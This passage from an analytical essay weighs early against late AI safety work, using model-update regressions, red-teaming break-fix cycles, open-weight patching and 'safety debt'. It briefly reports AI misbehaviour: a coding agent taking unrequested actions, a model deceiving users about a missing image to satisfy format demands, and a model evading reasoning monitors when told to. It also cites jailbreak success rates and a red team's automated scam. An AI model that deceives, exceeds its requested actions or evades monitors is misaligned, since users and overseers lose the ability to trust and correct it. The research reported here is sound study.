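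Permissions may matter even more in language model products than in ordinary software, because the underlying model keeps changing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take or attempt actions that users of its coding agent had not asked for, though it rarely did so. A company that had limited its agent's access from the start would face less risk from such a change.

### Repairs that disturb other behavior

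A programmer can usually find the lines of code that caused a fault, change them, and write a test that will fail if the fault comes back. Repairs sometimes break other features, which programmers call a regression, but someone can normally trace the connection. A language model has no such lines to change, because it uses the same billions of weights for almost everything it does, so training that changes one behavior can change others.

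This also makes a fault harder to describe. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that security flaws in ordinary software can usually be reproduced and explained. But when their team finds a prompt that makes a language model give a harmful answer, they may not know how often it will work, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same.

OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models show what can happen to a repair. The table below gives the percentage of answers without prohibited content in conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. It combines results from the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

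| Area | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November | GPT-5.2 Instant, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% | 99.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Hate | 74.0% | 80.6% | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| Harassment | 68.3% | 74.5% | 83.6% | 77.0% |

The October version included the fix for users in distress, and its scores for hate and harassment rose too. A month later, OpenAI released a more conversational model, and the failure rate on mental health rose from 5.6% to 11.7%. The December model more than reversed that increase, but its failure rate on hate almost doubled. Its score against known jailbreaks also fell, from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI attributed part of that drop to grading errors and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help.

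There are reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. Early data from real use suggested that the November model handled mental health slightly better than its predecessor, although OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that result. The tests also change. In October, OpenAI gave the August model a score of 51% for emotional reliance, but a month later it reported 69% for the same model. Changing the test can therefore shift a score by more than many of the regressions the test is supposed to detect.

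The December update also shows how following instructions can conflict with honesty. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, deceived users in 1.6% of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But when testers asked about a missing image and demanded an answer in a strict format, the share of deceptive answers rose from 34.3% to 88.8%. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over saying that the image was missing.

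Outside researchers have found similar unevenness across generations of models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight commercial releases with the same 726 prompts and collected more than 82,000 human ratings. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against the older ones, though Claude remained the safest family because it refused so often. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines a narrower risk, in which the user supplies harmful material and asks for an innocent-looking task. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses about 36% of the time, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. These studies show that safety gains don't automatically carry over to newer models, but they don't show that a particular repair caused a particular fault, because they compare different models.

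The problem also occurs outside safety. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied tasks that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong. They compared five pairs of small open models. On one set of programming problems, each old model solved between 121 and 296, and its replacement failed 17 to 40 of those. They tried to predict the failures from signals such as the new model's confidence, so that a company could send risky requests back to the old model. No signal worked best for every task and every update.

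Regressions are not inevitable, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra answered dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The effects of training can also spread in helpful ways. Microsoft post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

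Early safety post-training is less durable than an early fix in software. A company may pay for it before launch and lose part of it in an update three months later. Updates can also undo repairs made after release. The safety test remains useful, because the company can run it again on each new model.

### Faults that appear only in use

In the 171 projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, developers removed 44% of faults before coding began. They could do this because they had written down what the program should do and could check the plans against it, but nobody can write down everything people might say to a chatbot.

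OpenAI created its tests for mental health and emotional reliance along with the October 2025 repair, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. It builds its hardest tests from real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers. The company could have written a test for users in distress before launch, but not one based on these conversations, which didn't exist yet.

Microsoft's red team encountered the same limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that ready-made safety tests measure harms somebody has already defined, so they are little help when a model gains a new ability. The team therefore has people look for new harms. In one operation, they connected a model to speech software, prompted it with assurances that nobody would be hurt, and built a system that could run a telephone scam by itself.

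But developers can find many problems by exploring a model before release. The red team's report, published in January 2025, three months before the flattering GPT-4o update, describes role-playing as users who were grieving, depressed or intending to harm themselves. A company that did the same with its own chatbot would not have needed the public to reveal the danger. Developers also sometimes act on such findings before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

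Tests before release and evidence from real use can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users try to draw out unsafe answers about self-harm over long conversations. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the rules in 90.1% of its answers, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in live trials. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the live trials may have included too few people in danger to reveal the problem. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate.

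### How quickly a fix reaches users

When companies sold software on discs, a fix helped only the customers who installed it, but a company that hosts its own model can change it for everyone. ChatGPT users, for example, received the October 2025 repair without having to do anything. This makes waiting to add safety controls less dangerous, because the company can end the harm soon after it has a fix.

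Much ordinary software now runs on company servers too, so hosting matters more here than whether the product contains a language model. A bad change also spreads as fast as a good one, and the GPT-4o update spread within two days. A company may also update only some of its products. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, ChatGPT Work and the coding product Codex continued to use the July version.

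For models with public weights, fixes are even slower than they were for software on discs. The developer can publish a safer version, but the people most likely to misuse the old one have no reason to switch. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that attackers will keep getting better while the old model stays the same. A model that resists today's jailbreaks could be easy to break in 2035, when instructions for a biological weapon would be just as deadly. This argument about timing doesn't depend on Mcmurchie's examples of possible damage, which are guesses. A developer that publishes weights has to choose protections that will withstand attacks nobody has invented yet, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

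### New models in old products

Google reduced memory-safety flaws in Android while leaving most of the old code in place. Language model companies replace the central part of their product, the model, much more often. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on October 7, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another Luna update dated October 29.

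Replacing a model removes some faults without anyone repairing them. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes attacks that were evolved by software against four generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks that produced harmful content from one generation did so with another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A company that had spent heavily on blocking one model's particular weaknesses would have gained little protection for the next model.

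But the new model has faults of its own. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The researchers ran only three trials per model, so the exact differences are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worst in every trial. Old software code tends to get safer as people find and fix its flaws, and a company gives up part of that benefit each time it replaces its model.

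The rest of the product stays when the model is replaced. Character.AI could have replaced its model every month and still not known which of its users were children. Customers' automated processes, an agent's permissions and people's attachment to a chatbot's personality can all outlast the model they began with. Early work on these parts therefore keeps its value longer than early work on a model's answers.

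### Repeated attack and repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the work of securing an AI system to continue indefinitely. They recommend "break-fix cycles", in which one team attacks the system, another fixes the weaknesses found, and they repeat this until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 models. Because a fix can create a new risk, they suggest that continuous work by attackers and defenders may be better than a single round of testing.

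The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The team doesn't think anyone can rule out attacks altogether, and cites theoretical and experimental research in which a long enough prompt could produce any answer that a model had some chance of giving. By October 2024, the team had conducted more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The report doesn't give the cost of a cycle or compare cycles before and after release, so it offers expert experience but no evidence about the price of a retrofit.

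Repeating the same work for each new model lowers the ratio of late to early costs. Suppose a control costs $100,000 to build early or $300,000 to add late, and the company must spend another $50,000 to test and adjust it for each of the next eight models. The totals are $500,000 and $700,000. The late control still costs $200,000 more, but the ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.4. A company that looks only at the initial price will overestimate the share of its safety budget it can save by starting early.

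Microsoft's team hopes that prompt injections will become much less of a problem, as buffer overflows did. Those memory flaws were common in the early 2000s, before layers of protection and safer design reduced the problem. Android's experience with Rust supports the comparison, since much of the improvement came from building new code differently. But Rust prevents a whole class of mistakes with little downside for users. Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, a comparable redesign, so companies have more reason to put it off.

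### The idea of safety debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now and make later work harder. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) applies the idea to AI, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs.

On this account, the debt grows even if the developer leaves the safety controls alone. Developers in a hurry choose controls that work for today's models but not for more capable, less transparent ones. The controls then become less adequate as the models improve and people use them in new settings. GPT-6 Astra may be an example of a control becoming less reliable because the model changed, although the paper doesn't use it. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. OpenAI reports in its *Safety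 overview* that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try.

The paper gives four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than the ordinary kind:

- Capabilities and uses change unpredictably.
- Closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem.
- The harm falls largely on people outside the company.
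- Attackers, and AI systems themselves, may exploit the gap.

The harm to outsiders belongs in *H*, the harm from an incident, and strengthens the case for early work. The point about open problems doesn't strengthen that case, because if nobody knows how to build a control, a company can't build it before release and must instead decide whether to release the product at all.

As a remedy, the paper proposes a register of "debt cards". Each card would link a claim that the system is safe to the evidence for it and to the decisions the organization based on that claim. The register would also track how the evidence weakens over time, which could be useful after an update, when a company may still be relying on tests of the previous model.

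The paper argues a position, and its abstract reports no measured costs, so it can't show how fast safety debt grows, or even that it always does. Waiting may even lower the cost of a control, as with Anthropic's filters, which became far cheaper to run within a year. The debt cards could produce better evidence if companies also recorded how many hours they expected to spend closing each gap, checked the estimate every few months, and compared it with the hours they eventually spent.

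### The case for waiting

A company that designs controls before launch can only guess how people will use the product, so the controls may protect against the wrong things. It may spend its safety budget on malicious experts and find that the greatest harm comes from lonely people talking to the chatbot all night. The misplaced control blocks harmless requests from the first day, and the company still has to pay for the one it needed. If it waits, it can design the control around real conversations, use cheaper and better methods, and deliver it to every user at once. It may also find that the next model no longer has the fault.

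*Agents and Acquiring Debt* (willowbl00, 2026) recommends that teams commit to a design at "the last responsible moment" and suggests that AI moves that moment later. The essay is about design in general rather than safety controls, but its advice fits controls that are cheap to add and easy to change, such as a filter for a shop's chatbot.

The worked example shows how good a company's guesses need to be. With $500,000 of possible harm, waiting had an expected cost of $160,000 and the early approval step cost $100,000, so building early is worthwhile only if the company is more than 62.5% sure that the step would prevent the incident. If the harm would be $5 million, the expected cost of waiting rises to $1.06 million, and the company needs to be only about 9% sure. The case for waiting is strong for modest harms and weak for very large ones, even if the company's guesses are poor.

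Those guesses have often been better than the argument implies. *LLM Harms* (2025), a review of research on the dangers of language models, finds that many harms researchers predicted later appeared in real use. Several problems they identified in 2021 and 2022, including subtle stereotypes and false statements, were still present in 2025. The public record of incidents grew over the same period, though some of that growth must come from more people using the products. It is easier to predict that a harm will occur than to predict how often or in what form, so early research is more useful to a company for choosing what to test for than for setting a filter's exact limits.

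A trial with a small group of users can provide some real conversations without exposing everyone, but it reveals little about rare harms. OpenAI warns that its measurements from such trials have wide margins of error because these harms are so rare. It estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which would be about 15 people in a trial of 10,000. If the chatbot failed one in 20 of them, the company would have no failures to learn from in almost half of all weeks.
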